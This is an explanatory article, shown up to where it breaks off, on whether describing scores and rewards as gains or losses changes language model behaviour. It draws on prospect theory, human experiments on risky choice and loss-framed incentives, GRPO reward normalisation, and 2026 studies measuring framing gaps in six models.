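# Does framing evaluation feedback as gains or losses change language model behaviour?

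## What counts as a gain frame, a loss frame and the same payoff

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by describing the same situation differently. Psychologists have studied framing effects in people since the early 1980s. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may show similar effects. That matters to anyone who writes instructions for them, because those instructions often include scores, rewards and penalties.

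A developer might check a model's program with ten automatic tests. The developer can explain the grading by saying that the model starts at 0 and earns a point for each test its program passes, or that it starts at 10 and loses a point for each test its program fails. A program that passes seven tests scores 7 either way. The first explanation is a gain frame, which describes outcomes as things won, saved or earned. The second is a loss frame, which describes the same outcomes as things lost, deducted or not saved.

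These two versions are payoff-equivalent, meaning every action has the same consequences under both. An agent that always picks the action with the highest average score, called an expected-value maximiser, acts the same way under both. If a model reliably writes better code under one version, the wording must be responsible.

### Reference points and the value of a point

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, predicts no such difference. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that expected utility theory assigns value to final states, including whatever a person already has. Someone who holds 10 points and loses 3 ends with 7, the same as someone who holds none and wins 7. They argued that people do not choose this way and proposed prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.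 People also show loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more with them than an equal gain. The ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight is written λ, so λ = 1 means that gains and losses count equally.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function a specific form. For an outcome x, measured from the reference point:

- v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain (or zero)
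- v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

The exponent and the λ of 2.25 are medians estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students, and other experiments have found different values. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional point of gain or loss from the reference point counts for a little less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity.

For the ten tests, the function's reference point is 0 in the gain frame, so the eighth pass moves the outcome from +7 to +8. In the loss frame the reference point is 10, so the same pass moves the outcome from −3 to −2.

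| Test passed | Value added in the gain frame | Value added in the loss frame | Value to an expected-value maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1 |
| Eighth | 0.69 | 1.78 | 1 |
| Tenth | 0.67 | 2.25 | 1 |

The eighth pass is worth about two and a half times as much in the loss frame as in the gain frame, mostly because of λ. With λ set to 1, it would still be worth 0.79 in the loss frame against 0.69 in the gain frame, because −3 and −2 are closer to their reference point than 7 and 8 are to theirs. The curve also predicts where the extra effort should go. A person who follows it cares less about each pass than the one before in the gain frame, but more in the loss frame, where the tenth pass matters most.

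All of this assumes that "you start at 10" sets the reader's reference point at 10, which prospect theory doesn't guarantee. Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into a framing phase, in which a person forms a picture of the options, and a valuation phase, in which the person weighs them. They concede that they have no formal theory of the framing phase. A student who expects to score 6 may treat a 7 as a gain even when told "you start at 10". It is also unclear whether anything inside a language model works like a reference point. Researchers can fit the value function to a model's choices without settling that, since the function only describes choices.

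### Four kinds of framing

Researchers use "framing" for several different manipulations. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, attributed much of the disagreement in the literature to this, and separated risky-choice, attribute and goal framing. Incentive framing, which economists study mostly in connection with pay, is a fourth type.

**Risky-choice framing** describes a sure option and a gamble either both as gains or both as losses. In the classic problem, a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain frame, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss frame, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. People are expected to choose the sure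 option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

The value function yields this prediction if one treats lives like points and leaves probabilities as they are. Saving 200 people is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93. In the loss frame, 400 certain deaths come to about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to about −418, so the gamble looks better. λ multiplies both loss-frame numbers and so cannot change which is larger, which means the reversal comes from the curvature alone. A model's reversal in the disease problem is therefore evidence of a framing effect but not of loss aversion.

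The usual measure is the framing gap, the percentage-point difference between how often people or models choose an option under the gain frame and how often they choose it under the loss frame. For example, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compares each model's gap with a 10-point threshold that the researchers set in a written plan.

**Attribute framing** describes one feature of one thing in a positive or a negative way, such as calling ground beef 80% lean or 20% fat. People are expected to rate the thing higher under the positive label, for reasons that have little to do with prospect theory. According to Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, most researchers think that positive words call up positive associations. That explanation carries over easily to a system trained on text. *Same Probabilities, Different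 Advice* (2026) comes close to attribute framing. It asks a model about a single action that has either a P% chance of leading to a good outcome or a (100 − P)% chance of not leading to it. There is no sure alternative, so the value function does not predict a switch between safety and risk. The study also has a neutral prompt, which should help to show whether the gain wording or the loss wording moves the advice. But the neutral prompt gives "the estimated probability of a positive outcome", which leans towards the gain wording.

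**Goal framing** presents the reason for doing something as either the benefit of doing it or the harm of not doing it. For example, a prompt can tell a model that checking its work will catch errors, or that failing to check will let errors through. The classic explanation, based on loss aversion, predicts that the warning is more persuasive, but Kühberger notes that meta-analyses of human studies find very small effects, most of them not statistically significant.

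**Incentive framing** describes pay or points for performance as a bonus to earn or as a sum to keep from losing. The ten-test grading scheme is an example. The loss frame is predicted to make people work harder, since each unit of output is worth more to them under it. *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?*, a working paper that compares payoff-equivalent gain and loss contracts, reports that people worked harder under the loss contracts. But Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, compared sales bonuses paid afterwards with bonuses paid in advance and clawed back after a missed target, and found strong signs that the clawback version did harm.

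*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) puts incentive frames into prompts for models that bid in auctions. Its gain frame presents each outcome as a gain from zero. Its loss frame first gives the model the maximum it could win, then presents each outcome as a loss from that amount.

A result for one kind of framing is weak evidence about another. A model could show a large framing gap on the disease problem, because so many texts discuss it, and still put no more effort into a task when the prompt presents the points as deductions.

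### Before, during and after the work

The timing of a score also matters. A developer can state the scoring rule before the task, show a running total during it, or give the result at the end.

A rule announced beforehand can affect the whole attempt, including how much checking the model does and which approach it tries. If the developer announces a scoring rule, which sets the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, this can also change whether the model abstains (declines to answer). Most of the theory above applies to rules announced beforehand, because the model has yet to make its choices.

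A running tally matters mainly for an agent, a language model that acts over many steps in an environment. The two versions of the grading scheme give different tallies until the last test has run. Suppose that four of the ten tests have run and the program passed three. The gain-frame tally is 3 and the loss-frame tally is 9, and the gap of six points is the number of tests still to come. An agent that sees "9 out of 10" might reasonably conclude that it is nearly finished, and one that sees "3 out of 10" might conclude that it is doing badly. The agents would then be responding to different information as well as a different frame. To test the frame alone, an experimenter also has to state how many tests have run.

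A verdict on finished work can affect only a later attempt, and only if the verdict is in the model's context during that attempt. "You lost 3 points" conveys less than "you earned 7 out of 10" unless the model knows that the maximum was 10. Prospect theory predicts little about how a model will respond to a verdict unless the developer adds a further choice, such as whether to revise the program or hand it in.

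### When two descriptions pay the same

Two sets of payoffs are equivalent for an expected-value maximiser if multiplying every payoff in one set by the same positive number a and adding the same constant b gives the other. This changes the average payoff of each action from E to aE + b, so the action with the highest average stays the same.

Suppose a model can write either a cautious program that is certain to pass seven of ten tests or an ambitious one with an even chance of passing ten or three. The cautious program averages 7 points and the ambitious one 6.5. If every score is doubled and then reduced by 10, the averages become 4 and 3, so the cautious program still has the higher average. A developer who reports only the points lost on the original scale subtracts 10 from every score, so 7 becomes −3, but changes nothing else.

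The test assumes an agent that cares only about averages. An agent that values each extra point less as its total grows might choose differently after a real gift of 10 points. It is safer to compare descriptions with the same final totals, like the two versions of the grading scheme.

Replacing a gain with a loss of the same size changes the payoff, because it multiplies it by −1. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of respondents preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, while 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. They call this the reflection effect. It shows how people treat gains and losses, but the two problems offered different outcomes, so it doesn't show that people choose differently when only the description changes.

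Adding a threat to a prompt means the payoffs are no longer equivalent. If the prompt in the example of the cautious and ambitious programs also warned of a further 5-point penalty for any score below 8, the cautious program would drop to 2. The ambitious one would have an even chance of 10 or −2, an average of 4. An expected-value maximiser would then switch to the ambitious program, even without loss aversion. The same problem arises in comparing "you will earn a point for each pass" with "we will shut you down if you fail", because any difference in behaviour could come from the threat of shutdown.

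A deduction for each step can change which program scores higher, because the amount subtracted varies with what the agent does. Suppose a quick program takes 4 steps and passes seven tests, while a careful one takes 12 steps and passes nine. At one point per test passed and half a point off per step, the quick program nets 5 and the careful one 3, so the deduction reverses their order and rewards finishing early. It would be harmless only if every run took the same number of steps.

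Even the ten-test scheme has a weakness of this sort if the agent can stop before all the tests have run. An unrun test then scores the same as a failure in the earn-a-point version and the same as a pass in the lose-a-point version, so an agent that runs no tests scores 0 in the first and 10 in the second. The developer has to specify that all ten tests will run or that an unrun test counts as failed.

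Wording can also leave the payoffs unclear. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reviews the suggestion that some readers take the phrase to mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". For these readers, the sure option is better in the gain frame than in the loss frame, so it makes sense for them to choose differently in the two frames. In DeKay's own experiment, participants who saw complete descriptions of both options still showed a framing effect, though a smaller one. Ambiguity therefore probably explains part of the classic result, but not all of it. A model could read the phrases the same way, which is a good reason to describe every option completely in a prompt.

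Finally, a loss frame can include extra advice. Kühberger distinguishes equivalency framing, in which two descriptions cover the same facts, from emphasis framing, in which they direct attention to different facts. The loss frame in *Engineering Simplicity* includes the line "Think carefully about what you might lose". This line leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it is also an instruction to think carefully, and a model might respond to that instruction rather than to the loss.

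### Words in a prompt and rewards in training

So far, the model has read its score. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers score a model's attempts and make high-scoring behaviour more likely, the model normally never reads the score. A training program uses it to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The word "lose" in a prompt can affect a reply because the model has learned how people write about losing, and the effect lasts only while the word is in the model's input. A training reward of −1 has no such associations because the program uses it only as a number in a calculation, but the resulting change to the parameters carries over into later conversations.

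Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, removes the difference between gain and loss frames when it normalises rewards. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training then reinforces the attempts above the average and suppresses those below it. If four attempts pass 8, 7, 5 and 4 of 10 tests, the average is 6 and the normalised values are about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If the failed tests are instead recorded as negative rewards of −2, −3, −5 and −6, the average is −4 and the normalised values are the same.

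*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the general proof, in which the subtraction removes the added constant and the division removes the multiplier. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked the result numerically by shifting and rescaling the rewards of fixed groups of responses, and found no systematic change in the training signal. Describing the final reward as points earned or as points deducted therefore has no effect by itself in this kind of training. The wording can affect the model if a developer also writes the loss frame into the training prompts, because the model reads those before each attempt.

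The cancellation has limits that resemble the breaches of equivalence above. It requires applying the same shift or positive rescaling to every reward in the group, so a penalty on only some attempts does not cancel. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that if developers drop the division by the standard deviation, a shift still cancels but a rescaling does not. When developers add several rewards together, *MO-GRPO* proves that rescaling them separately can reverse which of two outputs ranks higher.

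Normalisation can also magnify small deductions. *ViRA* (2026) calculates that when one attempt in a group of twelve scores below the other eleven, which all score the same, its normalised value is −3.32 however small the shortfall. By comparison, a wrong answer gets −1 when half the answers in its group are right. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that receive a small reward or penalty at each step. When every attempt at a task fails, the final rewards are all equal, so the attempts differ only in their per-step amounts. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to full size, so a small penalty at each step can dominate what the agent learns from that task.

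## What experiments on people found

Results from people are the natural baseline for a model's framing gap. Gain or loss wording shifts people's choices between a safe option and a risky one fairly reliably, but it has a much weaker effect on how hard they work. In real workplaces, the average effect on effort is close to zero.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave the disease problem to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, who answered short questionnaires in class. A group of 152 students saw the gain frame and a separate group of 155 saw the loss frame.

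| Frame | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain ("200 people will be saved") | 72% | 28% |
| Loss ("400 people will die") | 22% | 78% |

The share of students who picked the sure programme was 50 percentage points higher under the first wording than under the second. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have picked the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

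Neither majority's choice is irrational on its own. Kühberger points out that a suitable utility function can justify preferring the sure programme. But no single utility function over the final number of survivors justifies both majorities' choices, which is a problem for expected utility theory.

The design also makes the problem unusually sensitive to wording. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a reader who only counts average lives has no reason to prefer either. The students could not answer that they were indifferent, so even a slight effect of wording would be enough to decide such a reader's choice.

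The shape of the value function alone predicts the reversal, but Tversky and Kahneman add another cause. They argue that people underweight moderate and high probabilities. This would make a one-third chance of saving everyone less attractive, which favours the sure option in the gain frame. It would also make a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths less frightening, which favours the gamble in the loss frame.

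Another problem in the same article shows that these habits can cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The sure gain and the gamble on losses, which 73% chose together, amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

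### How well the choice effect has held up

Later experiments mostly found an effect in the same direction, but usually smaller. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 papers, with nearly 30,000 participants, and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of that size means the share choosing a given option differs by roughly 15 percentage points between the gain and loss framings. The effect in the original disease experiment was more than one standard deviation.

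In many of these studies, more people gambled under the loss frame, but the more popular option was the same under both frames. A model with a 15-point gap between frames is therefore closer to people in a typical framing experiment than a model with a 50-point gap, even though the 50-point gap is more like the famous result.

The average effect across published studies can be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the 1998 data with p-curve, a method that corrects for this using the distribution of significant p-values. Citing that work, Kühberger's review concludes that variations in the task change the size of the effect but don't make it disappear. But the psychologists Heilman and Miclea list four studies, published between 1987 and 2001, that did not replicate the effect.

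### How much more a loss weighs than a gain

The disease problem can't measure loss aversion, so researchers usually estimate λ from other choices, such as gambles that combine a possible gain with a possible loss. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean λ was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. If someone with this λ valued money in proportion to the amount, they would accept a coin flip that could win them $100 only if the possible loss were below about $51.

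Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a lower figure, 1.31, in a meta-analysis limited to risky choices with both gains and losses. At that λ, the same person would risk up to about $76. Both figures are above 1, which means people are loss-averse on average, but the lower one makes the common rule of thumb that losses count double look less certain. Calling a model with a λ of 1.3 less loss-averse than people would be a mistake without checking which human estimate used a comparable method.

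The experiments also found that some people are gain-seeking, meaning that they give more weight to gains than to losses, even though people are loss-averse on average. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,524 people in total. In one, 500 people decided how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row. Others were uncertain but had the same average, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two kinds of rate to estimate how that person weighed gains against losses. The other experiment measured the same thing through people's willingness to exchange goods. In both, about three quarters of the participants were loss-averse and about one quarter were gain-seeking.

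The share of people who are gain-seeking may be larger outside university laboratories. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite Chapman, Snowberg, Wang and Camerer (2024), who found an average share of 22% in earlier lottery experiments but up to 59% in the general population.

These differences between people predicted behaviour. In the second stage of the transcription experiment, participants chose how many rows to complete under two further pay schemes. Each scheme gave them a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row and a 50% chance of receiving a fixed sum however much they worked. The fixed sum was likely to be $20 in one scheme and nothing in the other. An extra row was worth the same in both, so standard theory predicts equal effort. But someone who expects $20 may experience a small payment as a loss, and a loss-averse person can avoid that by working more.

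Across the two experiments, more loss-averse people responded more strongly to raised expectations. Gain-seeking people responded in the opposite direction on average in one experiment, and in the same direction but more weakly in the other. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when people do respond, because opposite responses cancel out. The results also suggest that reference points depend partly on what people expect.

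### Bonuses and penalties at work

If losses weigh more than gains, people should work harder to keep a bonus than to earn one. An early laboratory experiment by Hannan, Hoffman and Moser (2005) appeared to confirm this. According to IZA World of Labor, a series of research overviews for policymakers, 68 MBA students acted as employees and picked a number that stood for their effort, with higher numbers costing them more. Some had a contract that paid $20 plus $10 if the firm met its target, and others had one that paid $30 minus $10 if the firm missed it. Average effort was 57% of the maximum under the bonus contract and 74% under the penalty contract.

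Hossain and List (2012) tested the idea in a Chinese electronics factory. Some workers received a letter promising 80 yuan for each week in which they met a production target. Others received a letter provisionally granting them 320 yuan, from which the company would deduct 80 for each week they missed the target. The company paid everyone after four weeks, so only the wording differed. According to the IZA overview, productivity was about 1% higher under the deduction letter, and workers were between 2% and 9% more likely to meet the target. The effect appeared among assembly-line workers but not among product inspectors.

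Many similar experiments followed. Pierce and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 26 of them by Ferraro and Tracy (2022). In 21 of the 26, people produced more under the loss frame. The average effect, in standard deviations of output, varies greatly with the setting.

| Setting | Average effect of the loss frame | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 experiments | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
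| Laboratory-style tasks in the field | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

If output varies across workers with a standard deviation of 10 units, the overall average effect is 1.6 extra units, and the average effect in field experiments is 0.2 extra units.

Ferraro and Tracy suspect the laboratory figure is too high. The smaller and less precise experiments tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. A standard correction for this reduces the laboratory average to 0.02. Researchers had also overlooked two laboratory experiments, one in a long government report and the other in an article mostly about cheating. Without those two, the average would have been 0.52.

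Larger and newer tests also point to a small effect. In one, 853 online workers encoded words for a base payment and either a $1.50 bonus or a $1.50 penalty. When workers knew the target, the penalty group averaged 38 words and the bonus group 39. When they didn't, the penalty group averaged 41 and the bonus group 40. Ferraro and Tracy's own experiment found an effect of 0.12, but it was detectable only among the roughly one in five workers who preferred the loss-framed contract.

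The average effect was 0.24 when workers received the money in advance and 0.08 when only the wording changed, though this difference could easily be chance. A prompt that announces deductions gives the model nothing in advance, so 0.08 is probably the better baseline for comparison with prompts.

### When a clawback backfires

The car dealership experiment by Pierce and colleagues is much larger than most of these, with $66 million in bonuses at stake. The manufacturer set each dealer separate monthly sales targets for two groups of car models. A dealer who reached 110% of a target received $700 or $800 for every car sold in that group, including those sold before reaching the target. For a dealer with average targets, the car that brought sales to 110% was worth $22,300 in bonuses in the first group and $12,000 in the second.

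From May 2017, 140 dealers received the bonus at the start of each month and had to return whatever they hadn't earned. The other 154 received theirs afterwards, as usual. The schemes differed in more than wording, because early payment is also an interest-free loan, but a loan should, if anything, help a dealer sell cars.

Over four months, prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 2.31 cars per dealer per month, or 3.8% in an alternative analysis. This decline falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.086), but the data rule out a gain of more than about a third of a car a month. The decline came from the group with the smaller bonus, where sales fell by an estimated 15.4%, while sales in the other group hardly changed on average. Only 24% of the eligible dealers volunteered, so others might have reacted differently.

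Pierce and colleagues explain the result through gaming, meaning actions that protect a bonus without necessarily raising total sales. In their first example, a seller has a target of 10 for each of two goods. One plan is to sell 10 of each, for a total of 20. The other is to sell 9 of the first and 12 of the second, for a total of 21. Without a loss frame, the seller prefers the second plan. Under the loss frame, the seller counts the missing sale of the first good as a loss with an extra weight of 2. This lowers the second plan's value to 19, so the seller switches to the first plan, which sells less.

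In this example λ is 3, meaning that a missing sale counts three times as much as an additional one. The seller would switch at any λ above 2. Brown and colleagues report a mean slightly below 2.

Their other example has only one good and a target of 10. A cautious plan sells exactly 10. A bolder plan sells any whole number from 7 to 14, all equally likely, for an average of 10.5. It has a one-in-eight chance each of falling short by 3, 2 or 1, so its average shortfall is 0.75. An extra weight of 2 on shortfalls subtracts 1.5 from the bolder plan's average, leaving a score of 9. The cautious plan scores higher once λ exceeds about 1.67. A seller with a λ of 1.955 would therefore choose the cautious plan and a seller with a λ of 1.31 the bolder one, so the difference between the two meta-analyses' estimates can change which plan a seller chooses.

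The seller's caution is consistent with the disease problem, in which the loss frame makes people gamble, because the reference points are in different places. In the disease problem's loss frame, every death counts as a loss, so no outcome lies above the reference point, and the curvature of the value function favours the gamble. The seller's target lies in the middle of the possible outcomes. The cautious plan avoids losses completely, while the bolder one risks them for gains that count for less than losses.

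A loss frame generally favours whichever plan has the smaller expected shortfall, added up over all the targets. That plan isn't always the most productive. Pierce and colleagues prove that the frame cannot make a seller choose the less productive of two plans if there is a single target and the other plan is at least as likely to reach every level of output. Simple laboratory tasks usually meet this condition, because the only way to avoid a loss is to work harder. Dealers can also put their best salespeople on one group of cars, discount those cars, or delay a sale until the next month.

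The sales records fit this account. Prepaid dealers were less likely to finish the month just below the threshold for the larger bonus. Some sold enough extra cars to pass it, while others ended up far below it, and some of these may have turned to the other group. Pierce and colleagues also looked at months when a dealer sold no more than half of what the larger bonus required. Shifting effort to that bonus would have been pointless in those months, and prepayment seemed to raise sales of the other group towards their own threshold.

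But such months made up only 11% of the sample, and Pierce and colleagues developed their model after seeing the results. The model has some support from an experiment they cite, in which Ahrens, Bitter and Bosch-Rosa (2023) found that loss framing did harm in a coordination game, where players cannot be sure what the others will do.

A loss frame may also encourage dishonesty. The IZA overview describes an experiment in which 259 students searched grids for pairs of numbers that add up to ten. A bonus group earned €1.50 for each grid they solved, while a penalty group received €30 first and returned €1.50 for each grid they failed to solve. When the experimenters checked the answers, the penalty group solved about 2% more, which could be chance. When students reported their own scores and shredded their worksheets, the penalty group reported 76% more than the bonus group, and most of that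 difference must be cheating. But the overview also describes a proofreading experiment with planted bribes, in which people on pure penalty contracts were no more likely to accept a bribe than people on pure bonus contracts.

### Feedback on finished work

In all of these contracts, people knew the terms before they began. Kluger and DeNisi (1996) instead studied the effects of giving people feedback on work they had already done. Their meta-analysis covers 607 effect sizes (coincidentally the same number as in Brown and colleagues) and 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases.

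Whether the feedback was favourable or unfavourable did not explain the difference. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works by directing attention. It helps most when it keeps people's attention on the task and how to do it, and less as their attention moves towards themselves, for example to what a poor result implies about their ability.

This is only indirect evidence about gain and loss frames. Most of the comparisons are between feedback and no feedback, and favourable and unfavourable feedback report different results, whereas payoff-equivalent gain and loss frames describe the same result. Still, the evidence suggests that "you lost 3 points" could have quite different effects depending on whether the next sentence is about the failed tests or about the person who failed them.

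### Whether responding to the wording is a mistake

Kühberger argues that framing effects reflect adaptive ways of thinking and that it is inappropriate to treat them as proof of irrationality, as people often do. This dispute affects how to interpret a difference in a model's behaviour between gain and loss framings. The model could have learned something like loss aversion, or it could be interpreting the wording sensibly.

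One objection is that readers who take "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" to mean "at least" 200 and 400 have good reason to choose as the majorities did in 1981. Mandel (2014) found that most people read the numbers this way, and that the framing effect disappeared when the problem specified "exactly" 200 or 400.

The framing effect often survives clearer wording, as it did in DeKay's experiment. Ambiguous wording also can't explain the paired money choices, in which most people ended up with a combination that was $10 worse in every case. Their mistake shows that people can go wrong by considering gains and losses separately. It doesn't prove that the disease result is also a mistake, because the people making the money choices weren't comparing two descriptions of the same outcome.

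Another objection is that a speaker's choice of frame carries information. McKenzie and Nelson (2003) showed that people tend to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before and "half full" if it was empty before. Listeners inferred the cup's earlier state accordingly. A listener can thus learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, and would be ignoring evidence by treating them as the same.

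The extra information in a frame justifies a different choice only to the extent that it matters to the decision. A patient who hears a surgeon describe an operation by its death rate may reasonably infer that the surgeon thinks it unusually dangerous. In the disease problem, however, readers know the consequences of each programme and are told to assume that the estimates are exact, so a guess about the writer's point of view gives them little reason to switch programmes.

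Scoring instructions are closer to the surgeon's case. "You start with 10 points and lose one for each failed test" may suggest the grader expects nearly perfect work, while "you earn a point for each test you pass" may suggest any pass is welcome. A person or model that tries harder after the first sentence could be responding to that apparent expectation without being loss-averse. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by stating the same expected score in both versions.

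## One-shot choices and advice

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 pairs of gambles modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's and found that its preferences depended on whether a choice was presented as gains or losses. GPT-3 also showed two of the five other human biases they tested for.

Researchers have since run many tests of this kind on newer models. In each, a model reads a short description, gives a single answer and receives no reply. The strongest recent evidence comes from two experiments in autumn 2026, one on choices between a sure option and a gamble, the other on advice about a single action.

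### A sure option or a gamble

For *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models a version of the disease problem and three similar scenarios in November 2026. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All six answered without a reasoning stage and were much less capable than the leading models of that month.

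Each scenario puts something at risk: 600 people in a disease outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving everything, so both options save 200 on average. In the other two scenarios, the text gives only a range for that chance, from 10% to 50%.

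Chandramouli and Gernand originally wrote the outbreak and the fund as gains, and the storm and the wildfire as losses. With only those four versions, a model that takes fewer risks with lives than with equipment could have seemed to show a framing effect. They therefore rewrote each scenario in the opposite frame, changing "200 people are saved for certain", for example, to "400 people will die for certain". They also paraphrased each original scenario twice. They ran every version 30 times under each of four conditions, which produced 11,519 usable choices.

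In the simplest condition, where the models saw only the scenario, all six chose the safe option less often in the loss frame than in the gain frame. The framing gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time in the gain frame and 5% in the loss frame. All six gaps were larger than the roughly 15 points typical of experiments on people, and four were larger than the 50 points of the original disease experiment.

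### Does more information help?

In the other three conditions, the model could pick up to two, three or four information cards by title and read them before choosing. The seven cards covered each option's cost, benefits, timing, reliability, side effects and worst case, and who it would affect. Each card had one line per option. Models nearly always took as many cards as they could.

| Model | Gap with no cards | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
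|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Of the 18 gaps with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without them. Only two, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two, met the researchers' standard for a small gap, which requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within 10 points of zero. When the number of cards rose from two to four, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

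The large drop between no cards and two cards is hard to interpret because the prompt format also changed. The model answered straight away when there were no cards, but with cards it first had a short conversation in which it chose what to read. Chandramouli and Gernand had no condition in which a model went through the same conversation but learned nothing new, so the change of format could account for some of the drop.

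The cards also favoured the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the safe programme works immediately and has mild side effects, while the gamble takes about two weeks to work and could have unknown side effects. Only the benefits card gave the gamble an advantage. Most models mainly opened the reliability and worst-case cards, which focus on the gamble's uncertainty and what happens if it fails.

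Making a model more cautious almost automatically narrows the gap between the gain and loss frames. With cards, the models already chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in the gain frame, so any extra reason for caution mostly raised the rate in the loss frame. The gap can therefore shrink even if a model is no less sensitive to the wording.

Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an example. Its gap fell from 27 points with no cards to 7 with four. But in a regression covering all versions of the scenarios, the loss frame cut the odds of a safe choice about eightfold in both conditions. A cut of that size lowers a 90% share of safe choices to 53%, but a 99% share only to about 93%.

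The cards could also have helped by supplying the part of the outcome that each frame omits. In the outbreak scenario, the gain frame describes the safe option as saving 200 people, and the worst-case card adds that 400 are not saved. In the loss frame, the benefits card adds that the safe option saves 200. A model that opened both cards had seen the outcome described both ways before it chose. Testing this explanation separately from the push towards safety would require cards that favour neither option.

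The gap also depended on the exact wording. The two paraphrases kept the same numbers and frame as the original, but the gap without cards still varied across the three wordings by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A gap measured with a single wording is therefore a rough estimate at best.

### The student comparison

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State in October 2026. The students could open up to four cards in each scenario. When they had opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain frame and 49% in the loss frame. When they had opened more, there was no clear gap between the frames.

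This result can't show that information reduces framing effects in people, because the frame, the topic and the position in the survey all changed together. Every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, described as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, described as losses. The students may also have tired, since they opened all four cards in 54% of the gain-frame decisions but in only 34% of the loss-frame decisions. They also chose how much to read, so the decisions with more reading may have come from more careful students.

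For the same reasons, the difference between 69% and 49% isn't a good human baseline for the six models. The models also saw the mirrored scenarios, which no student did.

### Advice about a single action

People who ask a model for advice are often considering one action, such as accepting a treatment or signing a settlement. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues built 240 high-stakes scenarios of this kind, split equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights.

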